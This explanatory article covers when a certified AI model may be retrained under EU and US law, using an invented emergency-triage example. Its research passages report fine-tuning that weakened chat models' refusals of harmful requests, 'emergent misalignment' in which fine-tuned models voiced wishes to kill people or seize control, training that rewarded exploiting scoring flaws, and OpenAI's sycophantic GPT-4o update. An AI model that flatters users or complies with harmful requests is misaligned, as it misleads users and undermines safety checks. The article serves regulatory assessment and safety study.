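# Further training of a certified AI model: when it is allowed, what it does to the certificate, and who is responsible

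## What a certificate covers and what further training changes

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on learned parameters, which are numbers set by training on data. In some fields, a company may not sell a product built on such a model until the product has been found to meet set requirements. A regulator, an authorised outside body or the company itself makes this finding under a procedure laid down in law, and bases it largely on tests of the model as it stood at the time. Further training is any later change to the learned parameters, and it produces a model that those tests did not cover.

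The law usually allows further training. But a model's approval extends to the new version only if the original approval already covered the change, the change falls below a legal threshold, or someone assesses the new version. Most general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no such approval.

These rules mostly govern release rather than training. A manufacturer can train as many candidate versions as it likes on its own computers. The legal question arises when one of them replaces the approved version in use.

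### A triage model and the parties around it

In an invented example, a company builds a model that reads the vital signs, age and main complaint of each adult who arrives at an emergency department, and assigns an urgency level so that nurses know whom to see first. The company gets approval for version 1 and sells it to hospitals. Eighteen months later, it has retrained the model on a large stock of newer patient records and has version 2 ready to ship.

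The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI across the EU, has terms for most of the parties. The company is the provider. According to the legal definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. "Modifier" is a convenient word for anyone other than the original provider who trains or alters the model, such as a contractor who adjusts it to one hospital's patients.

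A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products before sale. It works under contract to the provider whose product it assesses. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised this arrangement. The regulator is the public authority that supervises the market and can intervene later. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices itself.

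In Europe the triage model probably needs approval on two grounds. The European Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, say that emergency triage systems may be medical devices if they meet the legal definition. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft as also placing them on the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses, Annex III. On that reading, software that only ranks emergency patients is "high-risk", the Act's term for systems that must meet its strictest requirements, while appointment tools and software that transcribes emergency calls are not. For a product covered on both grounds, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, directs the provider to the procedure for the product's own sector. The triage company therefore follows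 medical-device law, and the example assumes its device is in a class that needs a notified body.

### What the approval rests on

Conformity assessment is the EU's name for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. For high-risk AI, those requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The certification evidence for version 1 would therefore include test results on patients whose outcomes the company knows, a description of the training data, a risk analysis, and an account of how nurses can overrule the model. In the United States, the common route for devices is 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

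All of this applies first to a specific version of the model. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for governing updates to medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock such products after approval, so the parameters change only when a new version comes out. Even a change that the regulator has authorised beforehand needs controlled validation.

The approval is also specific to an intended purpose. The company had version 1 assessed for sorting adults by urgency in an emergency department. If it offers version 2 for children, or for deciding who can go home, the old evidence does not cover that use, no matter how little the parameters have changed.

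Some assessments also cover the provider's quality system, meaning its procedures for collecting data, testing, documenting and correcting faults. In one of the AI Act's own two procedures, a notified body examines both the quality system and the technical documentation. In the other, called internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself. A sound quality system is a reason to expect careful work on version 2, but it does not measure how version 2 performs.

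An experiment in *AEGIS* shows how much a model's performance can change while its purpose and type stay the same. Afdideh and colleagues retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over ten rounds and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model caught, rose from 0.723 in the first model to 0.809 in the sixth round, when the researchers added data from a second hospital. Specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left alone, fell from 0.933 to 0.881. The sixth-round version would catch 86 more of every 1,000 patients with sepsis, but false alarms would rise from 67 to 119 for every 1,000 patients without it. Yet the usual summary score, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.922 for both versions.

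Whether the sixth-round model is better depends on how serious a missed case and a false alarm are on a given ward, and this could not be determined from the first model's certificate. The later rounds were designed to exercise the paper's software and used deliberately ordinary models, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate how often retraining has such effects in hospitals.

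### Kinds of further training

"Retraining" and "fine-tuning" are imprecise terms. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) classify 48 techniques for altering a trained model by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model and in what type of model. They caution that a technique's place in the taxonomy does not mean that using it requires re-certification; whether it does depends on the purpose, the risk and the applicable law. The taxonomy also doesn't cover who makes the change, which can matter as much in law as the technique.

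Scheduled retraining is the simplest case, and version 2 of the triage model is an example. The provider retrains the model on newer or additional data, usually because conditions no longer match those in the original records. For example, the patients may be older, a new virus may be spreading, or the hospital may have bought different monitors. All the parameters may change, but the provider knows the timetable and the tests in advance. Scheduled retraining therefore suits a change plan, a description of later changes that the regulator approves together with the product. Emergency retraining after a sudden fall in accuracy is harder to describe in advance and may need its own review.

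A customer who fine-tunes a model adjusts the finished version on a smaller body of data, sometimes no more than tens or hundreds of labelled cases. A hospital in a retirement town might tune version 1 on data from its own patients. It can alter the original parameters, or leave them alone and train a small add-on module, usually called an adapter, which is easy to remove later. While the adapter is in place, the hospital is running a combination that the notified body never assessed. By fine-tuning the model, the hospital also becomes a modifier, and under the AI Act this can, depending on the circumstances, give it a provider's duties. Afdideh and colleagues observe that the Act offers no technical definition of fine-tuning, so calling a change fine-tuning does little to determine which duties apply.

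In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. For a language model, the ratings may come from people choosing between pairs of answers, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. A triage company might reward urgency levels that turned out to match what happened to the patient. An assessor has to look at the scoring rule as well as the data, because a rule that punishes long queues heavily and missed emergencies lightly will produce a model that keeps sick people waiting. The taxonomy classes this training as a parameter update like any other, but describes a change in the training objective as highly consequential for regulators.

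It is easy to overlook a change of underlying model because the provider may not train anything. Suppose the triage product passes the nurse's notes through a language model from an outside supplier, and the supplier replaces that model with a successor. Every learned parameter in that part of the product is now different. The nearest entry in the taxonomy is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one, and the authors think the new model may need to be assessed as a separate artefact. The case for a separate assessment looks stronger when the successor comes from another firm, which had no reason to imitate the old model and may disclose little about its training data.

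In continual learning, the parameters keep changing while the model is in use. The taxonomy separates a bounded form, in which the provider lists the new tasks in advance, from an open-ended form, in which the model learns from whatever data arrive. The open-ended form goes beyond what a change plan can specify. If the triage model learned from every patient it assessed, training and release would be the same event, and nobody could test a finished version 2 before it was used on the next patient. There is no sharp boundary between continual learning and retraining that uses small, constrained updates to avoid erasing what the model already knows.

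### Changes that involve no training

A provider can change what a model does without changing its parameters. It can rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), change the documents the model consults, connect the model to a tool such as the hospital's laboratory database, or filter its output. Some of these changes apply to only one request, but a production prompt or document collection is a stored part of the product. Afdideh and colleagues treat an update to either as a change to the system that needs version control like any other. They leave output filters and human review out of their taxonomy because neither changes the model or its inputs, but they accept that regulators may have reason to consider both.

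A change can also fall under the law without any training. The European Commission's *Article 3* page of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change to the AI system that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and the definition does not mention training. Instructing the triage model to rank chest pain lower could do more harm than carefully retraining it. But prompt changes and retraining need different checks. A prompt change leaves the parameters as the assessor tested them, and the provider can restore the old text in seconds. Retraining may change any of the model's responses, including those that nobody meant to change.

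### Which products need approval, and from when

Some products have needed approval for decades under the law of their own sector, but as of late 2026 the AI Act's assessments for high-risk systems have not begun.

| Product | Approval needed today | Assessment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices with AI, US | FDA clearance or authorisation | None, unless sold in the EU |
| Medical devices with AI, EU | Under medical-device law | Part of the same procedure, from 2 August 2028 |
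| AI safety components in toys, lifts and similar products, EU | Under the law for that product | Part of the same procedure, from 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, EU | None under the AI Act | From 2 December 2027, by a notified body or, where the provider fully applies recognised standards, by the provider |
| AI for hiring, education, credit and other listed uses, EU | None under the AI Act | From 2 December 2027, by the provider |
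| Aircraft and vehicle functions, EU | Under aviation or vehicle law | None |
| General-purpose models | Mostly none | None for the model itself |

Medical devices are by far the best-documented group. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning, the first of them in 1995. In Europe, manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and medical-device law. The August 2028 date applies only to products that already require outside assessment under sector law.

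Aircraft and vehicles fall under a part of the Act that leaves approval to aviation and vehicle authorities. Future aviation and vehicle rules are to include requirements matching the Act's, but Jacobs and colleagues found no conformity assessment that currently covers those requirements for vehicles. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same part of the Act, and machinery law is to add matching requirements by 2 August 2028.

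For most of the listed uses, from hiring to education, "certified" will mean that the provider has assessed itself. If version 2 needs a new assessment, the same provider will carry it out, which is a much weaker check than a second assessment by a notified body. AI systems below the high-risk level need no conformity assessment. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models must produce technical documentation and publish a summary of training content, among other duties. No one has to approve these models before release, but a product built on one can still be high-risk, and then the product needs a conformity assessment.

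A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its starting date under the AI Act stays outside the Act's high-risk rules, and the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays unchanged. The European Parliament and Council state in the amendment that any significant design change after that date brings in the full requirements, including conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 in any case, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, and this could apply to a triage model made for public hospitals. If the triage company sells version 1 in 2027 and ships a retrained version 2 in the autumn of 2028, the retraining could bring its product under the AI Act's high-risk rules for the first time, in addition to the medical-device rules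 that already applied.

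## How retraining can make the earlier evidence invalid

For the version 1 test report, testers might run the triage model on 5,000 past patients and compare its urgency levels with what later happened. If those patients resemble next year's patients, the result is a fair estimate of how version 1 will do next year. This reasoning generalizes from one group of patients to another, but it assumes the model's parameters stay the same. Retraining changes the parameters, so the reasoning no longer applies to the product on sale.

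### How a change spreads

Training looks for parameters that do better on the training examples. For language models, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the parameters of the original model and Δθ is the change to them. Each of the m examples consists of standing instructions s, a user's message u and a desired answer a. The procedure picks the Δθ that makes the desired answers most probable. The sum includes only training examples, so the formula puts no constraint on the model's answers to anything else.

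Those other answers can shift because a neural network shares parameters across tasks. Many of the parameters that help rate a patient with chest pain also help rate one with a sprained ankle. If the new records contain an unusual number of chest-pain cases, training adjusts the shared parameters to fit them, which may also change the ankle patient's rating. This unintended change will go unnoticed before release unless someone retests ankle patients.

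A provider can limit how far the effects of retraining spread by mixing in examples of behaviour it wants to keep, or by restricting how far the parameters may move. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses both methods mathematically. With the second method, the balance between safety and new skill depends on how sensitive the model is to parameter changes around its starting point. An assurance that the parameters moved only slightly is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed little.

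### What the old evidence still supports

An accuracy figure measured on version 1 applies only to version 1. The company can reuse the test patients for version 2 if none of their records went into the new training data. It can also carry over part of the old result by running both versions on the same patients. If the two assign the same urgency level to 99% of them, version 2's accuracy on those patients can be at most one percentage point lower, because the versions can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. The company can count disagreements without knowing what happened to the patients.

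Subgroup results are more fragile than overall results. Suppose the two versions disagree on 1% of the sample, and all of those cases are people over 85, who make up 5% of it. Version 2 then rates a fifth of that group differently, while overall accuracy hardly changes. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) cites earlier research in which models with similar overall accuracy differed in how their errors were distributed across demographic groups. After retraining, an earlier finding that the model works equally well for men and women needs a new check for each group.

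A formal proof shows that a property holds for every permitted input, for instance that the urgency level never drops when a patient's oxygen level falls and everything else stays the same. Such a proof normally uses the model's parameter values, so someone has to redo it after retraining. It remains valid if it covers a range of parameter values that includes the new ones, or if it concerns something outside the model. For example, a fixed rule in the surrounding software might give top urgency to every patient below a certain oxygen level, whatever the model's output. That guarantee holds for any version of the model, as long as the company doesn't change the rule and the oxygen readings still reach the rule in the same form.

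Retraining affects some process documents more than others. The description of the original training data remains accurate, but it no longer describes the product. Written procedures for testing and correcting faults remain useful if the staff followed them again. Some of the scientific reasoning may remain fully valid. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes between whether an output measures what it is supposed to measure and whether the evidence applies to the people and setting in which an institution uses it. Its example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, where the disease leaves visible signs. That biological link doesn't depend on the model's parameters, but it does depend on the labels, so retraining on billing codes instead of doctors' diagnoses would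 weaken it.

Safety tests look for behaviour that should be rare or absent, such as dangerous advice. Researchers have studied whether the results of these tests still hold after further training, mostly in language models. These models are generally not certified, and a model that only turns vital signs into an urgency level does not answer requests, so further training cannot make it stop refusing harmful ones. But the experiments are relevant to certified products that contain a language model, such as an assistant that answers nurses' questions about a patient's urgency level.

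### Harmless data and lost safeguards

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after the fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on uses that the two companies' policies prohibited. Another model, GPT-4, scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5. The researchers used the same standing instructions before and after, so those instructions could not explain any change in the rate.

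After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. With a second dataset, Dolly, the rates rose to 23.9% and 12.1%. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others in every case, so a retest that sampled only a few categories could have missed most of the damage. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was still about 20 to 22%, roughly four times the original. The fine-tuned models stayed competent at ordinary tasks, so a customer who tested only the task it cared about would have had no warning that they had become less safe.

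Both models are now old, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the same effect in the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which themselves predate the leading models of late 2026. Before fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from two specially aligned Llama 3 models never succeeded. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 85.7% of attempts succeeded against one and 59.6% against the other. Two other skills that the models had learned declined far less. If safety behaviour is more fragile than ordinary skill, good accuracy after retraining is poor evidence that the safeguards are intact.

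The cause is less certain than the effect. *DataShield* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's ability to recognise harm intact but makes it more willing to comply with requests in general. This is consistent with the content of a typical instruction dataset, where nearly every request gets a helpful answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists other explanations, including that the original safety training is brittle. A hospital that fine-tunes an AI assistant for nurses on its own archive of questions and answers might see the same effect. If the approved version reliably declined to recommend drug doses, the hospital would have to test whether the fine-tuned version still does.

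### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Further training can also produce misbehaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

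Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences, and used another AI model to score the completions. A model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy. GPT-4o showed the effect again. They ran the training twice for each open model. Only two open models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three showed it in one run, and the other seven in neither.

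Despite this apparently serious limit on the original finding, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training data. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), other researchers have obtained the effect with data on medicine, finance and extreme sports. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. This is partly to be expected, because a model trained to endanger patients will do badly on questions about people's safety. But truthfulness, which has less to do with the training material, also declined in seven of the 12.

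A triage company could train on reckless advice without knowing it, because a large archive of old records may contain bad decisions. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study in which training that taught models to exploit flaws in their scoring rule had a similar effect, even though the data contained nothing harmful. The scoring rule therefore deserves scrutiny even when the data look harmless.

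Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training earlier as a remedy. In five of the seven runs where training on insecure code produced misalignment, a version saved partway through had at least 90% of the new skill and no detectable misalignment. When the training data was reckless medical advice, no saved version had that much of the skill without detectable broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no clearly better-behaved version that had learned the training data equally well. Early stopping can also hide misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, one of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved much like its fully trained counterpart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three countermeasures reduced misbehaviour, but it still appeared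 in particular contexts, some of them harmless prompts. Such a model will pass a safety test that doesn't include those contexts.

These experiments compare training on insecure code with training on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that secure code also caused some deterioration, which their method subtracts. A regulator would want to compare the retrained model with the approved one, and by that comparison a model without "emergent misalignment" may still have become worse. The number of properties the provider measures also matters, because only five of the 15 affected cases in the code experiments showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. Testing for only one would often have missed the other.

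### One recipe, different models

Three of the open models in those experiments became misaligned in one training run and not in the other. Repeating the same training can give a different result, and Choi and colleagues measured how often this happens with ordinary accuracy. They use "model recipe" to mean everything that determines the outcome of training apart from chance: the starting model, the data, the training procedure and its settings, the software, and the rules for what may vary at random. The chance comes from the random seed, a number that determines things such as which examples a run draws from the data and in what order.

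The researchers trained nine language models to detect made-up answers to questions, using four amounts of data for each. They ran each of the 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on genuine and on made-up answers, so guessing would give 0.50. A run failed if its balanced accuracy fell below 0.70.

One recipe, based on the model RoBERTa-large, averaged 0.884 over 59 runs. Most runs scored around 0.97, but 12 fell below the threshold, and several did little better than guessing. A company that relied on the published average and ran this recipe once would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting a model below the threshold. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the threshold, 15 fell below it in more than one run in ten.

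New data could matter even more than a new seed. A recipe based on the smaller model BERT-base passed in all 59 runs on questions. When the researchers applied the same procedure to made-up statements in dialogues, 20 of 29 runs failed, and for summaries 5 of 29 did. By their definition, retraining on a new year of hospital records is also a new recipe. It is probably a smaller change than going from questions to dialogues, so failures may be rarer, but the old runs cannot show that.

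A handful of good runs is also weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. A recipe that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a failure. After 22 runs that chance is just under 10%, so Choi and colleagues require at least 22 clean runs to conclude, with 90% confidence, that a recipe fails no more than one time in ten. To conclude with 99% confidence that it fails no more than 1% of the time, they require 459. They surveyed the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned language models, and none reported how often training failed.

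If the triage company tests version 2 itself against a suitable threshold, it can catch a failed run, and Choi and colleagues agree that counting failures doesn't replace that check. It is dangerous to use a test of one run as evidence for another, for instance when a supplier trains a separate copy for each hospital and tests only the first. Better training can reduce the failures. One model failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and in 2% under another that trained longer in smaller steps. All these results concern accuracy on one family of tasks, and they don't show how much safety behaviour varies between runs.

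### An update withdrawn after three days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a product that needed no certificate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by giving answers that look better to raters but aren't.

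The developer and blogger Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already received five major updates by then. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model and including fine-tuning on ideal responses. The company wanted the April version to be more intuitive and helpful. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the result to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. People may well approve of a flattering answer when they get it, so such feedback can improve while the model's advice gets worse.

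OpenAI had a procedure for testing updates, which Willison praises the company for describing in detail. The update went through this procedure, but users still noticed the flattery almost at once. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company learned that problems of behaviour and personality need the same testing as any safety risk. This implies that sycophancy had not previously counted as a reason to stop a release in the way a safety failure did. Any confidence users had in the older version's manner came from using it, and OpenAI had no check as strict as its safety tests to show that the new version had the same manner.

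OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The old parameters came back unchanged, so the old test results applied again to the model in use. A rollback is therefore one of the few parameter changes that need little new evidence. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even three days exposed many people to the withdrawn version. The company also said it would revise its training techniques and the model's standing instructions to make it less sycophantic.

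### When a neighbouring system changes

Evidence about a system can also become invalid when nobody has changed that system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), illustrates this with an imagined hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation. System B advises on anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients whom A rated as high risk. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses tighter alarm thresholds for these high-risk patients. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's output.

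A's supplier then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. Suppose the old version rated 30 of every 100 elderly patients as high risk and the new version rates 20. C now gives looser alarm thresholds to the ten who moved to a lower risk class. C's supplier tested its product with tight thresholds for patients like these, so the results don't show how often C will miss a deterioration in them under looser ones.

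There can also be consequences further along the chain. B may become less cautious with the anaesthetic for the same ten patients. If C raises the alarm late, D may release a bed too early. But the ten may really be at lower risk, in which case the ward would benefit from fewer false alarms. Nobody can tell from the existing assessments which outcome to expect, because B, C and D were assessed with the old scores as input.

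A's update followed a change plan, and CERRE thinks it would probably not be a substantial modification when judged on its own. B, C and D have not changed. Each supplier could therefore have its paperwork in order while the hospital's patients faced a new risk. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that failures in AI systems that work through many steps often come from the way parts interact, so tests have to cover the whole sequence. In CERRE's hospital, that would mean running data from past patients through all four systems with A's new scores. For this test, A's supplier would have to announce the update, and the hospital would have to know which systems use the scores.

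### The cost of leaving a model alone

An unchanged model can also lose accuracy because its patients change. Suppose version 1 of the triage model gives the right urgency level to 95% of patients under 75 and to 85% of older patients. If a fifth of arrivals are in the older group, overall accuracy is 93%. If the town's population ages and that share rises to half, overall accuracy falls to 90%, even though accuracy within each age group stays the same.

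In this example, the company could have predicted the fall from its old subgroup results. It couldn't do that if the meaning of the measurements changed. During an outbreak of a new virus, a temperature and breathing rate that used to indicate a mild infection might be early signs of something much worse, and the old results would be wrong for every group that catches the virus. Nurses may also come to trust the model and overrule it less often, so that errors they once corrected reach patients. Mukundan and colleagues require evidence to hold for the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which people will use the system, and locking a model doesn't guarantee that any of these will stay the same.

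In the sepsis experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, refusing to retrain would have meant keeping the version that missed more cases. Ward staff who can handle the retrained model's extra false alarms might reasonably consider the old model more dangerous, even if it was the certified one.

There is little research on how quickly approval evidence goes out of date. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating multi-step AI systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with validity over time. Measuring the decline in a hospital is also difficult because the model influences the outcomes used to judge it. A patient the model rates as urgent is seen sooner and may recover as a result, so a correct rating can look like a false alarm. If the company then retrains on those records without accounting for the early treatment, version 2 may learn to rate such patients as less urgent.

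The triage company therefore cannot treat the original test report as proof that keeping version 1 is safe. It needs to test both versions on recent patients to compare how well version 1 works now with how well version 2 would work in its place.

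## Deciding whether a planned retraining needs new approval

Suppose the triage company has tested both versions on recent patients, found that version 2 did better, and wants to release it to hospitals. It first has to work out whether the approval for version 1 covers version 2. Under the EU AI Act, that depends on whether the retraining is a substantial modification. Under US device law, it depends on whether the change could affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Neither law has a general exemption for improvements, so version 2 may need new approval even though it did better in the test.

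The AI Act's test has no effect until the high-risk rules start to apply, so if the triage company releases version 2 in Europe in 2026, whether it needs approval depends only on medical-device law. The test will also matter for products already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply. Those products are exempt until their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and they guide interpretation but are not binding.

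### The three questions in the AI Act

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system that has already had one. The definition in Article 3(23) applies to changes made after the system has gone on the market, and it breaks down into three questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
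2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI? If so, the system needs a new assessment.
3. If it doesn't affect compliance, does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed? If so, the system needs a new assessment. Otherwise it does not.

The Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must have foreseen the change. The file for version 1 might state that the company will retrain once a year on records from the same hospitals, and will release the result only if accuracy stays above a set minimum in every age group. An assessor can examine that commitment, whereas a statement that the company "may improve the model from time to time" is too vague to examine and so is a weak basis for skipping a new assessment. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment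 leaves fewer later changes to reassess.

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that keep learning in use. The recital that explains it, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 128* (2024), describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Changes to their algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a triage model might adjust its cut-off for top urgency from day to day within a range the company has already tested. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a model that drifted out of the range would lose the exception.

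Version 2 of the triage model comes from scheduled retraining of a locked model, a case where the recital and the definition do not quite match. According to the recital, any change that may affect compliance produces a new system, with an exception only for systems that keep learning. On its own, that would require a new assessment even for retraining the company had planned in detail. However, the definition in Article 3(23) excludes every foreseen change, for any kind of system. An article takes precedence over a recital, so planned retraining of a locked model should qualify for this exclusion. CERRE's view of the recalibrated risk model in its hospital example fits this reading.

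If the provider did not foresee the change, the next question is whether it affects compliance with the requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The meaning of "affects" is unclear. If it meant only that the new version breaks a requirement, the test would add little, because the provider is already barred from selling a non-compliant system. If it meant any measurable difference in accuracy, almost every retraining would need a new assessment.

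CERRE proposes criteria between these extremes. A change would need new approval if it added functions that create or increase risks, or if it significantly altered performance or properties such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Where feasible, regulators could add numerical thresholds, but the outcome would depend heavily on which measure they chose. In the sepsis experiment, a threshold based only on the usual summary score would have classed the retraining as no change.

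Older product law offers some help with improvements. The AI Act borrowed the idea of substantial modification from it, and the Commission's *Blue Guide* of 2022 explains how it works there. As CERRE summarises the guide, a modified product counts as new if three conditions hold:

- its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen;
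- someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. By these criteria, retraining that only reduces risk would not be substantial. The guide isn't binding, but a provider could use it to argue that an improved model needs no new assessment. The provider would have to show that retraining did not make the model worse for any group of patients.

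The last question is whether the intended purpose changes. SpringLex's *Annex VII* gives the Act's definition, which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A new sales brochure could therefore change the purpose on its own. CERRE thinks a move from one use on the Act's high-risk list to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification. It is much less certain about extending a system within a single listed use.

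### Trials with real users

The test covers only changes to a system already on the market, so trials are hard to classify. The triage company might send half of a hospital's patients to version 2 and compare the results. According to CERRE, such a comparison in a live service could count as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the company may need a new assessment before the trial starts.

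The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests under a separate route that requires a testing plan, registration, informed consent and supervision by the market authority. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this route, which had covered only the listed uses, to AI in products such as medical devices. Consent will be difficult to get from emergency patients, so it is simpler for the company to run version 2 on stored records. This keeps the work in development while version 1 continues to make the actual ratings.

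### How much testing to repeat

A substantial modification leads to a full new conformity assessment, but CERRE reports that under the *Blue Guide*, the provider need not repeat tests for aspects that the modification does not affect. The provider also updates the technical documentation only where the change has an impact.

This rule works well for machines made of separate parts. If a manufacturer replaces the motor of a lift, the earlier fire tests on the cabin lining remain valid. A retrained neural network has no such parts, so the triage company has to show that a given kind of rating is unaffected, which usually requires a test.

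Under the rule, if the company changed only the parameters, it can keep its tests of how nurses read the screen, how the software connects to hospital records, and how the fixed oxygen rule responds to low readings. It has to measure accuracy, subgroup results and robustness again.

### Who decides

If a notified body issued the certificate under the AI Act's own procedure, that body makes the final decision. Point 4.7 of Annex VII, which SpringLex reproduces, requires the provider to tell the body before making any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The provider must also report any such change it discovers has already happened. The body then decides whether the system needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. For a supplement, the body must still assess and approve the change.

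The duty to report is broader than the duty to undergo a new assessment, because a provider must report a change that could affect compliance, while the definition of substantial modification covers a change that does. Suppose a company retrains a facial recognition system and its own tests show no loss of accuracy for any skin tone. The company may be right that the change is not substantial. But retraining could have affected accuracy, so the company should tell the notified body, and the supplement is suited to this kind of case.

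When the notified body examines technical documentation, it can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get full access to the training and test data where this is relevant and necessary. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. SpringLex also gives a separate rule for the quality system. If the provider wants to change its approved procedures, for instance by moving from manual to automatic retraining, the notified body decides whether those procedures need reassessment.

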